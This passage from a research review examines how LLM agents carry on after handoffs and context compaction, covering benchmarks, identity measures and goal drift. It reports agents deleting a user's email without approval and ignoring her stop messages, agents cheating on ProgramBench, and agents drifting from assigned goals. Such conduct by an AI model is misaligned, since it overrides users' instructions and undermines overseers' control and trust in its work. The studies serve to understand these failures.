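Having any record cut the median number of events by 20 to 59 per cent and the total number of prompt tokens by 42 to 63 per cent. The raw trace made the opening prompt about twelve times as long but still saved tokens overall, because the successor needed far fewer turns. KC and Budathoki call the extra work caused by a poor record *handoff debt*.

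The differences in medians somewhat overstate the savings. When KC and Budathoki paired each run with the repository-only run from the same handoff point, the estimated reductions in events were smaller in all nine comparisons. For Qwen with the raw trace, the 95 per cent interval was 42 to 50 per cent, compared with a 59 per cent difference in medians. For Gemma with structured notes, the interval was only 1 to 18 per cent. The totals also leave out the work of writing the notes.

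The gains in tasks solved were less consistent. The raw trace produced statistically significant gains for all three successors, but the two kinds of notes did so only for Devstral.

Even Devstral's gains need a closer look, because the first agent had already solved the task at 61 of the 181 handoff points. A successor that did nothing at all would have scored 34 per cent, which is what Devstral scored with the repository alone. The published percentages imply that it finished 15 of the 110 incomplete tasks and spoiled 14 of the 61 that were already solved. With a summary, it finished 18 and spoiled one. So 13 of its 17 extra successes came from leaving finished work alone. (At the other ten points, the first agent had broken something that used to work.)

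These results help with the substitution argument because the repository-only runs show how much a successor could do without the record. The experiment also gives no sign that a model has a special ability to use its own traces. Qwen gained 6.1 points from the Qwen trace, while Gemma gained 6.6 and Devstral 14.9. In another experiment with different first agents, Devstral's median fell from 173 events to 95 when it inherited its own trace, and from 175 to 73 when it inherited Qwen's. The handoff points differed, so that comparison is rough.

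Comparing only scores can also miss differences in how models continue a task. With the raw trace, Gemma and Devstral each solved 49.2 per cent of the tasks, but Gemma used a median of 21 events and Devstral 73. Much of that gap probably comes from Devstral's general tendency to use more events, since it also used over three times as many as Gemma when it started tasks from scratch.

The experiment doesn't include a comparison with the first run continuing without a break. It compares only A′ with B, so it can't show whether the original run had anything that its record left out.

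### Recent text against organised notes

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to making that comparison. Its benchmark, HSC-Bench, gives six models unfinished work by GPT-5 and tests two abilities separately. In 300 evidence-recovery tasks, the receiving model has to name the lines of code relevant to a bug. In 739 continuation tasks, it has to continue a conversation, a series of tool calls or a coding progress report without losing earlier decisions or repeating finished actions.

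The main comparison is between two kinds of record with the same number of tokens. One is a recent transcript, which contains the end of the history in its original words. The other is structured state, written by GPT-4.1, which lists facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. For the continuation tasks, the models also received the full history as a reference.

The line score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of named lines that are relevant with the share of relevant lines that the model names. The mean score is the average percentage of criteria met, and a task counts as passed only if the model meets every criterion.

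| Receiving model | Line score: recent; structured | Tasks passed (%): recent; structured; full | Mean score: recent; structured; full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.075; 0.229 | 44.7; 52.1; 57.9 | 89.73; 92.76; 94.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.121; 0.263 | 41.1; 50.2; 52.1 | 87.19; 91.05; 92.77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.033; 0.189 | 35.0; 47.2; 55.3 | 85.29; 89.54; 92.65 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.089; 0.250 | 36.7; 47.2; 51.6 | 86.71; 89.84; 92.37 |
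| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.147; 0.261 | 30.7; 42.9; 53.9 | 77.96; 85.83; 90.65 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.031; 0.192 | 27.5; 36.5; 42.2 | 82.78; 79.45; 88.90 |

Structured state improved evidence recovery for every model, mostly because it contained the evidence. When the source history mentioned relevant files, structured state retained 93 per cent of their paths on average, compared with 12.6 per cent for the recent transcript. Li and colleagues also wrote a simple rule that copied file paths and line numbers from the structured state. It identified relevant files about as well as the language models did, so the notes explain nearly all of the models' success at that task. But the rule scored only 0.080 at identifying individual lines, well below every model.

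An agent that is good at finding code isn't always good at continuing the work. Gemini was almost the best at the first but second to last at the second. A receiver may also have the right information and fail to act on it. In 19 tasks, the structured state and the recent transcript both stated that an address update was complete. Two of the 114 continuations from structured state repeated the update anyway, and none from the transcript did, though two cases are weak evidence about which record is safer.

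Kimi K2 is the exception. With structured state, it met every criterion on 67 more tasks than with the recent transcript, but its mean score fell by 3.33 points. Its scores rose by 6.05 points on conversational tasks and fell by 9.43 on tool tasks, which were more numerous. On tasks where it missed at least one criterion, its average score works out at about 68 per cent with structured state, compared with 76 per cent with the recent transcript.

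The gains in tasks passed depend heavily on the checklist. When Li and colleagues added a criterion that the order status also match in another field of the report, five of the six gains, including Kimi's, became losses, and only GPT-5.4 kept a gain. Most of the losses were within the margin of error, but these pass rates are a poor basis for choosing a form of handoff.

Li and colleagues screened out continuation tasks that didn't need the history. They had GPT-5.4 try 1,130 candidate tasks with only the final request, only the user's messages or only the output format, and dropped those on which it scored too high. Tasks also had to be manageable with the full history. This screening is valuable because a task that can be solved without the history doesn't test what the receiver inherited. The limits were fairly loose, though, because an easy task could stay in even if GPT-5.4 scored 80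 per cent with the user's messages alone. The screening also removed tasks on which a short recent transcript was enough for a very high score, which may have favoured structured state in the comparison.

The result closest to the substitution argument comes from GPT-5 continuing from its own full history. It had a mean score of 93.63 and passed 53.0 per cent of tasks. GPT-5.4 did better on both measures, while DeepSeek and Gemini had lower means but passed slightly more tasks. On these tasks, having done the earlier work gave GPT-5 no clear advantage over a model that had only read about it. But GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it probably had little private reasoning to carry over, and the tasks mostly test whether a model can report what the history contains. More might be lost if another model took over from an agent halfway through a plan it had not written down.

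### How much to pass on

In both *Handoff Debt* and HSC-Bench, the fullest record did best on average. The results of *ContinuityBench*, which varied how much history interrupted agents received, seem to conflict with this, but they are weak evidence by themselves. A summary alone beat a summary plus the full action history in 11 of 18 settings. If each setting were a fair coin toss, the summary alone would win 11 or more about 24 per cent of the time. The result does show that adding history can fail to help. The studies also differ in what the agents received. *ContinuityBench* added the history to a summary, whereas the other two supplied the history instead of a summary, so their agents didn't have to reconcile two accounts of the same work.

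A record is most useful when it contains something the successor can't find elsewhere. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) distinguishes progress that exists only in the context, such as the candidates an agent has ruled out in a search, from progress that the environment preserves, such as edits to a file. The successor can't tell from the files which test failed or why the agent changed its approach. This fits *Handoff Debt*, where the raw trace raised Devstral's success rate by 10.7 points after the first edit and by 19.4 points after an edit that followed a failure.

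But a longer record also contains more mistakes and dead ends. KC and Budathoki found that some successors trusted the first agent's wrong interpretation, and others struggled to separate useful evidence in a raw trace from abandoned ideas. Short notes, however, left out an exact test command or a warning. In one task only the raw trace led to a solution, and in another only the structured notes did. Each was run only once, so luck could explain either result.

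An agent can even pick up the wrong goal from a record. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave models a prepared history that included a switch of goal. Most then drifted from their goal, though most of the newer models had resisted drift when they produced the whole run themselves.

*Behavioral Continuity in Agentic LLMs* goes further and argues that adding context is the wrong fix for an agent whose role keeps changing. Its program stores the agent's role, constraints and goals as explicit variables and updates them by fixed rules. In all five models tested, this kept the agent's role more stable, while longer context made behaviour less stable. However, the test suite has only five cases and was designed alongside the program. It also mainly measures whether an agent stays in its role, rather than whether it finishes a repair.

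Length alone can't explain these results. In HSC-Bench, GPT-5.4 averaged 92.76 with structured state but 87.34 with a prose summary of the same length, which was lower than its score with the recent transcript. Part of the gap arose because some summaries had been cut short and the structured notes for coding reports used extra information about the required fields. With those cases excluded, structured state still led by 3.04 points. The content a developer chooses to pass on therefore matters more than the number of tokens.

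### The same notes in different models

A team that replaces the model behind an agent often keeps the agent's description and memories and expects the same behaviour. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested that expectation with three open-weight models and multiple-choice decisions about following rules under pressure. Each model received the same description of a careful assistant and the same three invented memories of resisting pressure.

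Gemma followed the rules in 97.1 per cent of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5 per cent and GLM in 93.8 per cent. Gemma's rate was significantly higher than each of the others, while DeepSeek's and GLM's didn't differ measurably. When asked in advance, every model promised strong compliance in every run, so the promises didn't predict which models would comply more often.

Removing the description and memories barely changed how GLM or DeepSeek behaved. The two models already behaved alike, at least when the prompt still contained the rules, so their similarity doesn't show that the notes carried the agent's identity from one to the other. The notes made a clear difference only to Gemma, whose compliance was 5.8 points higher with them. Even a perfect substitution of one model for another doesn't prove that continuity lies in the notes, because similar training may explain it.

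None of the three models had written these memories, so the experiment can't show whether an agent works better with its own. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and Ray that comes closer to testing this. In that study, notes with fixed fields transferred reliably to a new model, but with compressed prose notes, switching models shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 points, depending on the direction of the switch.

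### Apparent and genuine identity

The substitution argument treats an agent as whatever gets the task done. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, think this kind of evidence can mislead. An agent might correctly state its name, role and safety rules whenever someone asks, yet act without all of them in force. They call this the difference between apparent and genuine agent identity.

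They make the difference precise by breaking an identity into ingredients, g₁ to gₖ, that a program can check for. For the a.py agent, these might be its role as a code editor, the goal of removing the function, and the rule against touching b.py. An ingredient is active at a step if it is present in a way that can affect the next model call. A rule in a memory file is therefore inactive until something retrieves it. The test then looks at a window of several steps and asks one of two questions:

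Occurrence: for every i there is a step j at which gᵢ is active.

Co-instantiation: there is a step j at which every gᵢ is active.

Every ingredient can appear in some model call without any single call containing them all. Suppose the agent's role is in the context only at the first step, its goal only at the second, and the rule to leave b.py alone only at the third. If the agent chooses its edit at the second step, that rule is not in its context.

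The *weak persistence score* is the share of windows with occurrence, and the *strong persistence score* is the share with co-instantiation. The strong score cannot exceed the weak one. If one ingredient is active only at even steps and another only at odd steps, the weak score is 1 and the strong score is 0. Perrier and Bennett derive this result logically and leave measurements on real agents to future work.

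The distinction is useful, but even the strong score only requires all the ingredients to be active together at some step in the window, which may not be the step at which the agent acts. An agent could have its full instructions at the first step, lose the rule about b.py, and edit the file at the fourth, and the window would still count as a success. With a one-step window, occurrence and co-instantiation are the same. A tester who cares about actions should therefore check the context at the steps where the agent acts.

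The strong score depends on what the program gives the model and hardly at all on the model itself, which is more awkward for the idea of genuine identity. A program that repeats the full description at every call will get a perfect score even if it uses a different model each time, and Kang and colleagues' results show that those models may behave differently. Perrier and Bennett say that co-instantiation is necessary but not sufficient for identity to govern behaviour, so this limits the measure but doesn't refute their theory.

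### What the identity tests measure

An earlier paper, Perrier and Bennett (2025), *Agent Identity Evals*, proposed five tests:

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Identifiability | Do repeated copies of the agent give the expected name or role? |
| Continuity | Does the agent recall facts from earlier in the session, such as an ID number? |
| Consistency | Does it give matching answers to paraphrased questions? |
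| Persistence | Does its description of itself and its goals stay similar across sessions? |
| Recovery | After something pushes it off course, do corrections bring it back? |

These tests mostly measure recall and self-description. An agent can pass the continuity test by reading its ID number in the transcript, and any other model given the same transcript would pass too.

The persistence formula is also flawed because it divides the change between one session and the next by the largest change between any two sessions of the same agent. With only two sessions, those are the same number, so the score is close to 0 unless the two descriptions are identical. With eleven sessions, an agent that drifts by equal steps in one direction scores about 0.9, no matter how far it ends up from where it began.

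In the first set of experiments, which used GPT-4o-mini, every reported score was either 0 or 1. Identifiability was 0 in all five experiments, which Perrier and Bennett partly attribute to a strict threshold. The scores were only loosely related to performance. In one experiment, the agent had a perfect persistence score both with and without a retrieval memory, but chose and described its tools better without the memory. In another, it planned well despite failing the recovery test. Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that the relationship isn't straightforward, and these results give little reason to use an identity score to predict whether an agent will finish its task.

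### Whether continuity needs a stronger identity

Perrier and Bennett argue for a stronger notion mainly on grounds of safety. A privacy rule protects nobody if the agent can recite it on Monday but doesn't have it in its context when it sends a file on Tuesday. They are also interested in machine consciousness, because some proposed signs of it rely on a stable account of oneself. They discuss one postulate that requires all the ingredients of a conscious moment to be present at a single step, and another that allows them to be spread over time. They don't claim that a high score on either measure would show that an agent is conscious.

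The objection is that work can continue without any of this. *ATANT* (2026) defines continuity as a property of a whole system that carries forward what still matters, updates it when circumstances change, and reconstructs it in a useful form later. The definition doesn't require the same model, or even the same agent. If the function is gone from a.py, b.py is untouched and the tests pass, the user has lost nothing by having a second model do half the work.

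The objection seems right for these tests. The privacy example doesn't count against it, because an agent that drops a rule has failed to carry forward something that still matters. But the example does show that asking the agent about the rule is a poor way to test for it. Someone who wants the rule to apply when the agent sends a file should check the context of that call and then the file itself. Neither check depends on whether the agent is the same one that first received the rule.

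## How much earlier history still shapes later actions

An agent can have a rule in its context and still break it. If the agent edits b.py even though the transcript includes an instruction not to, checking the context won't explain the edit. To find out whether the rule influences the agent, an experimenter has to remove or change the rule and see whether the agent's actions change.

### Measuring the influence of history

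State dependence is a change in later behaviour caused by a change in earlier history, with the present situation held fixed. Let h be the earlier history and x the present situation, which includes the latest request and tool result. The files and everything else outside the model must also be the same in both runs. The next action depends on the history if replacing h with some other history h′ changes the distribution:

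P(a | h, x; θ) ≠ P(a | h′, x; θ)

Total-variation distance measures the size of the change. For two distributions P and Q,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|,

where the sum covers every possible action. Suppose the agent has finished with a.py and will either run the tests or edit b.py. With the full history, it runs the tests with probability 0.9 and edits b.py with probability 0.1. With a summary that omits the exemption, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, because 0.3 of the probability has moved from one action to the other. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and a distance of 1 means that they have no action in common.

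Experimenters can't observe these probabilities directly, so they estimate them by sampling actions, which tends to make the distance look larger than it is. Suppose there are two possible actions, and each has a probability of one half in both contexts. If 24 samples from one context contain 14 test runs and 24 from the other contain 11, the measured distance is 3/24, or 0.125, although the true distance is zero. Over many repetitions, the measured distance would average about 0.11, because chance differences in either direction count as positive. An experimenter can estimate this noise by comparing two batches of samples from the same context, then subtract it from the measured distance. The correction is rough, since noise inflates small distances more than large ones.

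The distance also doesn't show which behaviour is better. A large distance may reflect a harmless choice, such as which of two files to read first.

A tester can measure an agent's recall by asking it a question, but recall differs from dependence on earlier history. An agent could correctly answer a question about b.py's exemption and then edit the file anyway. Another could fail the question because it has lost the exemption, yet leave b.py alone because its summary lists the tests as the next step.

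### Compaction in AppWorld

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to compaction in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps. The model MiniMax-M3 carried out the tasks and wrote the summaries, using the compaction method of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Each compaction merges the previous summary and everything since then into a new summary.

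For every decision between one compaction and the next, the researchers built a context with the full history and three shorter ones:

- the previous summary, followed by the recent events word for word
- the new summary, which covers both
- the previous summary, with the recent events left out

All four contexts then continued with the same recorded steps, so the agent always faced the same decision. The researchers sampled 24 next actions from each context without executing them, and compared the main request that each action made to an app. After correction for noise, the average distance from full-history behaviour was 0.149 when the context kept the recent events word for word, 0.233 with the new summary and 0.289 when the context left them out.

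By this measure, summarising the recent events preserved about 40 per cent of the benefit of keeping them word for word, since (0.289 − 0.233) / (0.289 − 0.149) = 0.4. This figure is only a rough guide, because distances of this kind can't simply be added together. Even the word-for-word version differed from the full history, since the previous summary had already replaced everything before the recent events.

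Compaction also made the agent worse at ending a task. Min and colleagues took the last decision of each run that had included a compaction and sampled ten next actions from each of three contexts, including the summary and the full history. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6 per cent of samples with the summary and 66.6 per cent with the full history. It ended the task in the required form in 37.3 per cent of samples with the summary and 60.6 per cent with the full history. Most of the shortfall therefore came from continuing when it should have stopped, rather than from ending the task in the wrong form.

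Oddly, the agent ended the task most often when it had only the most recent messages, doing so in 77.2 per cent of samples. A short context that ends with the last successful step may make it clearer that nothing is left to do. But the comparison uses the point where each recorded run ended, and some runs may have ended too early.

To see where a run goes after a single sampled action, the researchers also let the agent continue. They restored the apps to their state at 590 compactions and ran the agent for up to five actions, sometimes with the raw recent history and sometimes with the new summary and the latest turn. This produced 4,640 short runs. At the first action, the summary led to 10.8 more blocked actions per 100 runs than the raw history did. A blocked action is one for which AppWorld returns an error. In some cases, the summary gave the wrong variable name, and the code that used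 it failed.

Repeated actions (exact copies of earlier calls) rose by only 0.031 per run at the first action. The increase was larger at the second action and stayed above zero afterwards. This order makes sense if the agent first acts on something it no longer has, gets an error, and then looks it up again. *CompAct-Bench* also finds that agents often repeat work after compaction loses progress, sometimes until they use up their budget.

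Min and colleagues list three possible causes that their experiments can't fully separate. The summary may omit information, misstate the progress made, or contain information that the agent fails to use. The failures that Chen and colleagues collected include clear cases of the first two. The agent that never checked Tom had a summary that left him out. Another agent had correctly identified an 18-inch-tall performer as Tom Thumb, but its summary named Jeffrey Hudson instead, and the agent then searched for the wrong person.

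Min and colleagues argue that lost information can't be the whole explanation because the agent can query the apps again. But the agent has to notice that something is missing before it can look it up, and the lookup itself may be one of the repeated actions that the researchers count as harm. The apps may also have no record of why the agent rejected an option.

### Recent messages against summaries

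If summaries weaken the influence of recent events, a program might do as well by keeping only the latest messages. On 147 AppWorld tasks, this method matched or slightly beat summaries at budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. At the tightest budget, below 4,000 tokens, it completed only 42.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 72.8 per cent for summaries. Both methods did worse than the full history at every budget.

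The test suited the simple method because the program always kept the original task, and the agent could look up most other facts again. The agent could also tell from the latest messages where it was in the task. With a very small budget, however, those messages cover only the last few steps, so the agent has to look up older facts, and each new result pushes something else out of the context. That probably explains the collapse, since agents that had only recent messages took many more steps on harder tasks.

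Even at moderate budgets, the two methods don't always perform equally well. The table shows results on AppWorld's 168 test tasks with small budgets. The figures for GPT-5.6 Luna come from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026), and the rest from Min and colleagues. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed with the full history, with recent messages only, and with summaries.

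| Model | All tasks | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 85.7; 63.7; 71.4 | 95.6; 92.1; 87.7 | 75.4; 33.3; 60.3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 82.7; 58.3; 46.1 | 93.9; 93.0; 80.7 | 77.8; 27.8; 25.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.1; 53.2; 76.8 | 97.7; 95.9; 95.9 | 69.8; 18.5; 57.1 |

On easy tasks, all three models did at least as well with recent messages as with summaries. On hard tasks, they did badly with recent messages, though Kimi did just as badly with summaries. The better method therefore depends on how much old information a task requires and how well the model writes and uses summaries.

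Compaction also made success less repeatable. With the full history, MiniMax-M3 solved 77.4 per cent of tasks in both of two runs and 94.0 per cent in at least one. With summaries, these figures fell to 59.5 and 83.3 per cent. The average success rate alone doesn't show whether the agent can no longer solve certain tasks or now solves them only some of the time.

### Changing who writes the summary

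In the AppWorld study, the same model wrote the summaries and acted on them, so a bad result could have come from either step. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the acting model and changed only the summariser. On SWE-bench Verified, the acting model solved 55.5 per cent of tasks with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, 50.5 per cent with its own, and 49.0 per cent with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Runs needed only about one summary on average.

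The difference between the best and worst summarisers is 13 tasks out of 200, and some of it could be luck. A stronger summariser may also add information to the history. If it works out the cause of the bug while writing the summary, the acting model gets help that the original transcript would not have provided.

Agents can perform even worse when a weaker model writes their summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave three acting models summaries written by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On PaperBench, where agents reimplement published machine-learning research, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no clear loss, perhaps because Haiku comes from the same developer. The test covered only three papers with two runs each, so these differences are uncertain.

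Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full history in a file that the agent could read back. This was no better than ordinary summaries for any model, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell to about 0.24.

Starting compaction at 160,000 rather than 380,000 tokens made little difference for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The large losses in AppWorld occurred with budgets of a few thousand tokens, so they may overstate the harm for agents that compact much later.

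Min and colleagues tried to improve the summaries by changing the summariser's instructions. They gave a model pairs of summaries, marked to show which had caused fewer blocked and repeated actions, and had it propose better instructions. The instructions that did best on a separate set of tasks raised MiniMax-M3's success rate from 71.4 to 77.1 per cent and Kimi's from 46.1 to 84.5 per cent, slightly above the 82.7 per cent Kimi achieved with the full history.

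But these instructions include advice about AppWorld, such as which app holds the user's contacts and which call ends a task. A summary that includes this advice may give the agent information it had not yet discovered. The higher success rate is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that the summaries preserve more of the history's influence.

### Plans that the summariser made up

A summary can also influence the agent too much. Min and Chen collected 29 sets of instructions for summarisers from widely used agent systems, and 21 of them call for decisions or next steps. The summariser therefore has to write plans as well as a record of what happened, and the acting model can't easily distinguish the plans from the record.

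In one AppWorld task, the user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log, changed to show that they had not meditated today. The summary recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out. The agent deleted the meditation line instead of changing the answer to "no", and failed in two of three runs. The user's original request was still in the context each time.

Min and Chen traced 29 of 35 failed runs to an action that carried out an entry in the summary. Of those 29 entries, 22 were unsupported by what the apps had returned, and three contradicted it. The count would mean more with a comparison to successful runs, because an agent that works through a list of next steps will also follow the summary when it succeeds. Unsupported entries were also correct 90.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as supported ones, at 92.2 per cent.

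Removing the unsupported entries provides stronger evidence. When the researchers had a separate model delete them, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate on the test tasks rose from 76.8 to 82.1 per cent, with the same acting model and summariser in both conditions. However, MiniMax-M3's success rate on office tasks fell by one point, so the method doesn't help everywhere.

### Lost instructions

An agent can lose a rule without its benchmark score changing. ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used, asks agents to rebuild a program without copying the original, going online, or wrapping the original in new code. These three rules appear only in the first message, and each compaction replaces the whole context, including that message, with a summary. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each summary builds on the one before,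 so a lost rule rarely comes back.

Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Scores didn't reveal these losses because they measure how many tests the rebuilt program passes. The missing rules can't explain why agents started cheating in these runs, since the cheating began before the first compaction.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions between users and agents. Summaries lost 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8 per cent of the instructions about what to leave alone, like the exemption for b.py.

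The best-known case of such a loss outside a laboratory happened to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, in February 2026. She had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. The agent started deleting her email instead. In a post reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Yue explained that the method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction.

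The compaction explanation is plausible but unproven. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, another user suggested that standing instructions to be proactive might have been responsible. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, and that she hadn't yet worked this part out. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes the compaction explanation to her without confirming it.

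The loss of the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue sent it three messages between 6:01 and 6:03 pm telling it to stop. The messages may have been queued until the agent finished what it was doing, or the agent may have received and ignored them. To establish the cause, an investigator would need the summary, the contexts of the later calls, and reruns with the original instruction restored.

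A controlled test shows that the proposed cause can produce this kind of failure. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS 120B a similar inbox task and told it not to act until the user approved. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message to continue that didn't authorise deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. When that message also restated the rule, it deleted emails in 13.

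The difference between 0 and 30 doesn't isolate the effect of compaction, because the agent received the message to continue only after compaction. The agent might have taken that message as permission even with its full history, and only a run with both the message and the full history could rule this out. The difference between 30 and 13 is easier to interpret, since both conditions used the same summaries and the same mailbox. It shows that the agent's behaviour depended on the rule, though the agent could still break the rule just after reading it.

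The summaries kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions that had no restatement. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries lost the rule. In the other 47, it deleted nothing. Using lost rules to estimate violations would therefore give too high a number here, and counting only violations would miss most of the losses.

Wang and colleagues account for agents that would have complied anyway with a measure they call effective retention:

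ER = (c_compacted − c_none) / (c_restated − c_none)

The three terms are the model's compliance rates after compaction, when it never had the rule, and when the rule is restated after compaction. In one set of two-choice tests, models made the permitted choice 54.4 per cent of the time after compaction and 98.4 per cent with the rule restated. If they would have made it half the time without the rule, effective retention would be (54.4 − 50)/(98.4 − 50), or about 9 per cent. Compliance rose to 96.2 per cent when a separate model listed the user's rules and added the list to each summary.

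### When an inherited history does harm

Some histories ought to have less influence than they do. *Inherited Goal Drift* tests this with a simulated investment fund in which an agent has instructions to maximise profit, while messages from others press it to choose environmentally friendly stocks. The drift score at each step is

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in the others) / total budget.

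If 80 per cent of the budget is in profitable stocks and 20 per cent in the others, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 means that the agent has abandoned its goal.

The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B, and also Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without extended reasoning. When these models ran the simulation themselves for 30 steps, they all stayed at or near zero drift. Only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted under the pressure. The researchers then had each newer model take over one of GPT-4o-mini's drifting runs for ten more steps, using ten random seeds.

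Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini drifted further after taking over. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct goal but struggled to carry it out, so a recall test would not have detected their failure. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal.

In a second test, GPT-4o-mini ran the fund with instructions to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then go back to maximising profit. A newer model took over ten steps after the goal changed back. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the other models recognised that profit was now the goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited.

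These takeovers don't meet the definition of state dependence, because they change the present situation along with the history. The new model inherits GPT-4o-mini's investments as well as its transcript, and any model that took over that portfolio would start with a high drift score. A cleaner test would give a second copy of the model the same investments without the old transcript. Qwen and standard Gemini provide the clearest evidence that the history itself did harm, because they moved further from the goal, which inherited stocks can't explain.

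GPT-5-mini consistently returned fully to the goal when the instructions explicitly told agents to use the whole budget, including stocks they already held, but failed to do so when the instructions were less explicit. Some of the measured drift may therefore be reasonable uncertainty about whether to sell old stocks.

An agent's own history can have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed its standing instructions to favour low emissions. Standard Claude and Qwen consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude usually did too when it reasoned first.

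The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents were instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but faced pressure to rank them by medical need. Only Qwen still showed notable drift after taking over a drifting run. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. A queue may also be easier to correct, since an agent can reorder it without selling anything. The emergency-room tests used only five seeds, and none of the models was newer than late 2025, so the results are weak evidence about how current models handle an inherited history.

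## Carrying out an intention after a delay

Suppose the user asks the agent working on a.py to email a colleague, Dana, once the tests pass. The agent now has a deferred intention, which is an action to carry out at a later time or when a given event occurs. When the tests pass, the instruction may be far back in the context, and Dana's name won't appear in the test results.

### Three kinds of delay

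A longer delay can mean that more time has passed on the clock, that the agent has taken more steps, or that more text separates the instruction from the moment to act. These usually grow together, but an experimenter can vary each one alone:

| Version of the task | Clock time | Tool calls | Text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 minutes | 4 | 2,000 tokens |
| Longer wait | 3 days | 4 | 2,000 tokens |
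| More steps | 10 minutes | 20 short ones | 2,000 tokens |
| More text | 10 minutes | 4 | 50,000 tokens |

A longer wait matters only if the model's input reflects the time or the environment has changed. Programs usually supply the time as text, but *ChronoState* (2026) describes a system that passes it to the model through a channel outside the visible prompt.

Extra steps give the agent more chances to email Dana too early. If it does so with probability 0.02 at each step, the chance of a premature email is about 8 per cent over four steps (1 − 0.98⁴) and 33 per cent over twenty. Extra text makes the agent less likely to connect the test results with the instruction.

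### Remembering and acting

Psychologists call the ability to carry out deferred intentions *prospective memory*, and the recall of past information *retrospective memory*. Suppose a user tells an agent to email a colleague when the tests pass. If the user later asks whom to email, the question reminds the agent of the instruction. Without that reminder, the agent has to recognise the tests passing as the event it was waiting for, fit the email in with its other work, and not send it again later.

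Research on people distinguishes event-based intentions, such as giving a friend a message on meeting them, from time-based ones, such as taking a pill at nine. Time-based intentions have no outside cue, so the person has to check the clock. Psychologists have found that holding an intention in mind can slow down whatever else a person is doing, and that people sometimes repeat an action they have already completed. A well-known test is Virtual Week, a board game that Rendell and Craik developed in 2000 to study ageing. Each circuit represents a day, and players have to remember errands while making choices about everyday activities.

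*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of memory in language models using identical dialogues. In one example, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi, chats about other things, and later says they have arrived. The model should then remind them about the cello. In the matched test of retrospective memory, the user asks where the cello is. GPT-4o answered such questions correctly at least 98 per cent of the time in contexts of up to 100,000 tokens, but its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90 per cent to under 40 per cent as the dialogue grew. The researchers lengthened the dialogues by inserting other conversations, so the number of turns increased along with the amount of text.

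However, the user in these dialogues never asked for a reminder, so the model had to work out that one would be welcome and give it at the right moment. When Zhang and colleagues added an explicit request, GPT-4.1's success on tasks like the cello one rose from 57.4 to 100 per cent in the standard dialogues, and from 31.5 to 80.6 per cent at 40,000 tokens. The fall from 100 to 80.6 per cent is the better measure of how delay affects carrying out an intention.

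A model that gives more of the reminders users need can also give more unnecessary ones. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 gave 98 per cent of the needed reminders, but stayed silent in only 44 per cent of cases where the problem had already gone away. GPT-4o gave 63 per cent of the needed reminders and stayed silent in 83 per cent of cases where the problem had gone away.

Another experiment comes closer to varying text alone. The researchers inserted one competition mathematics problem before the moment to act and kept the model's full reasoning in the context. Success fell from about 76 per cent after 3,000 tokens of reasoning to 40 per cent after 50,000. But harder problems also tended to have longer reasoning, so length may not be the only cause of the drop. Reminders were more common after correct solutions than after wrong ones of similar length (47.1 against 37.8 per cent), and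 Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that failed attempts leave less "spare reasoning capacity". They call the gap statistically robust, but with 272 and 143 trials it is only about 1.8 standard errors, short of the usual threshold for significance.

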